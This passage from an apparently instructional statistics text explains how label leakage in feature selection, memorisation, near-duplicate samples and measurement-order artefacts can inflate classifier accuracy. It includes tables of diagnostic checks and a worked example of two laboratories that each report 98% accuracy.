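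The second half of this rule doesn't work for training accuracy, which rises with the number of features, p, even on pure noise. Held-out accuracy is the right measure, but a rise with p is still ambiguous because leakage through feature selection can also cause it. The table compares four cases using formulas from earlier sections. In the last row, the class means differ by 0.1 standard deviations in every feature, and a nearest-centroid classifier is trained on equal numbers of samples from each class.

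| What the analyst measures | 1,000 features, 50 samples | 5,000 features, 50 samples | 5,000 features, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best training accuracy of a flat boundary, noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean held-out accuracy, noise | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cross-validation after selecting 100 features on all samples, noise | 99% | above 99.9% | 85% |
| Clean held-out accuracy, real difference | 70% | 88% | 99.6% |

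Adding features raises the score in both of the last two rows. Adding samples lowers the score when feature selection has leaked the labels and raises it when the difference is real. An analyst therefore has to vary the number of samples and the number of features, for example by training on random subsets of each while keeping the test samples separate.

Even when the classes really differ, held-out accuracy doesn't always rise as p grows, and it can fall if the extra features are useless. An artefact gives the same pattern as an effect of interest.

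### Which check detects which mechanism?

The table assumes that the analyst applies each check on its own.

| Check | Memorised training data | Luck, or the best of many analyses | Feature selection using test labels | Near-copies of test samples | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test set | Detects | Detects | Detects | Only with new people or objects | Only with a different set-up |
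| Permuting labels and rerunning everything | Detects | Detects, if the rerun includes the choice | Detects | Only when shuffling whole groups | Misses |
| Holding out whole groups | Detects | Misses | Only when repeating the selection | Detects | Only if it differs between groups |
| Standardising each sample | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Only in overall level or spread |
| Negative-control features | Detects | Misses | Detects, with enough features | Sometimes | If it affects those features |
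| Random order of measurement | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Prevents those that depend on time |

A high score on negative-control features signals a problem without identifying it, since memorisation, leakage and artefacts can all cause one.

### How can the same 98% lead to two verdicts?

Suppose two laboratories each measure 2,000 intensities in blood samples from 30 patients and 30 controls, and each reports a cross-validated accuracy of 98% (59 of 60 samples). Random guessing would do this well about once in 2 × 10¹⁶ tries, so a chance draw of test samples can't explain either result.

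One laboratory chose the 50 features most strongly correlated with the labels before it cross-validated an averaging rule. For these numbers, the formula for leaked selection gives an apparent accuracy of 98% on pure noise. The analyst shuffles the labels 999 times and repeats the selection each time. 480 of these runs reach at least 98%, so p = 481/1,000, or about 0.48. When the analyst selects features separately within each training fold, accuracy falls to 31 correct out of 60. The 98% therefore came from leakage, and the data give no evidence of a difference between patients and controls.

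The other laboratory selected no features. Its classifier compares each sample's sum of squares with a threshold learned from the training folds. None of 999 runs with shuffled labels reaches 98% accuracy, so p = 0.001. Without retraining, the classifier also correctly labels 39 of 40 new samples measured in the same way. These results show that the distributions of the classes differ.

After the analyst standardises each sample, accuracy drops to about 50%, which suggests that the classes differ in overall level or spread. With 2,000 independent features, a 7% difference in standard deviation would be enough for 98% accuracy. The instrument also records 300 channels that blood can't affect. The same 7% difference should give about 79% accuracy on those channels, and the classifier gets 47 of 60 samples right (78%).

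The laboratory measured all the controls before all the patients, according to its records. When it measures the stored samples again in random order, accuracy falls to 32 out of 60. In this case, the classifier had correctly detected a change in the instrument. If accuracy had stayed at 98%, the difference would have to lie in the samples themselves, though it could still have come from how each group's blood was collected or stored.
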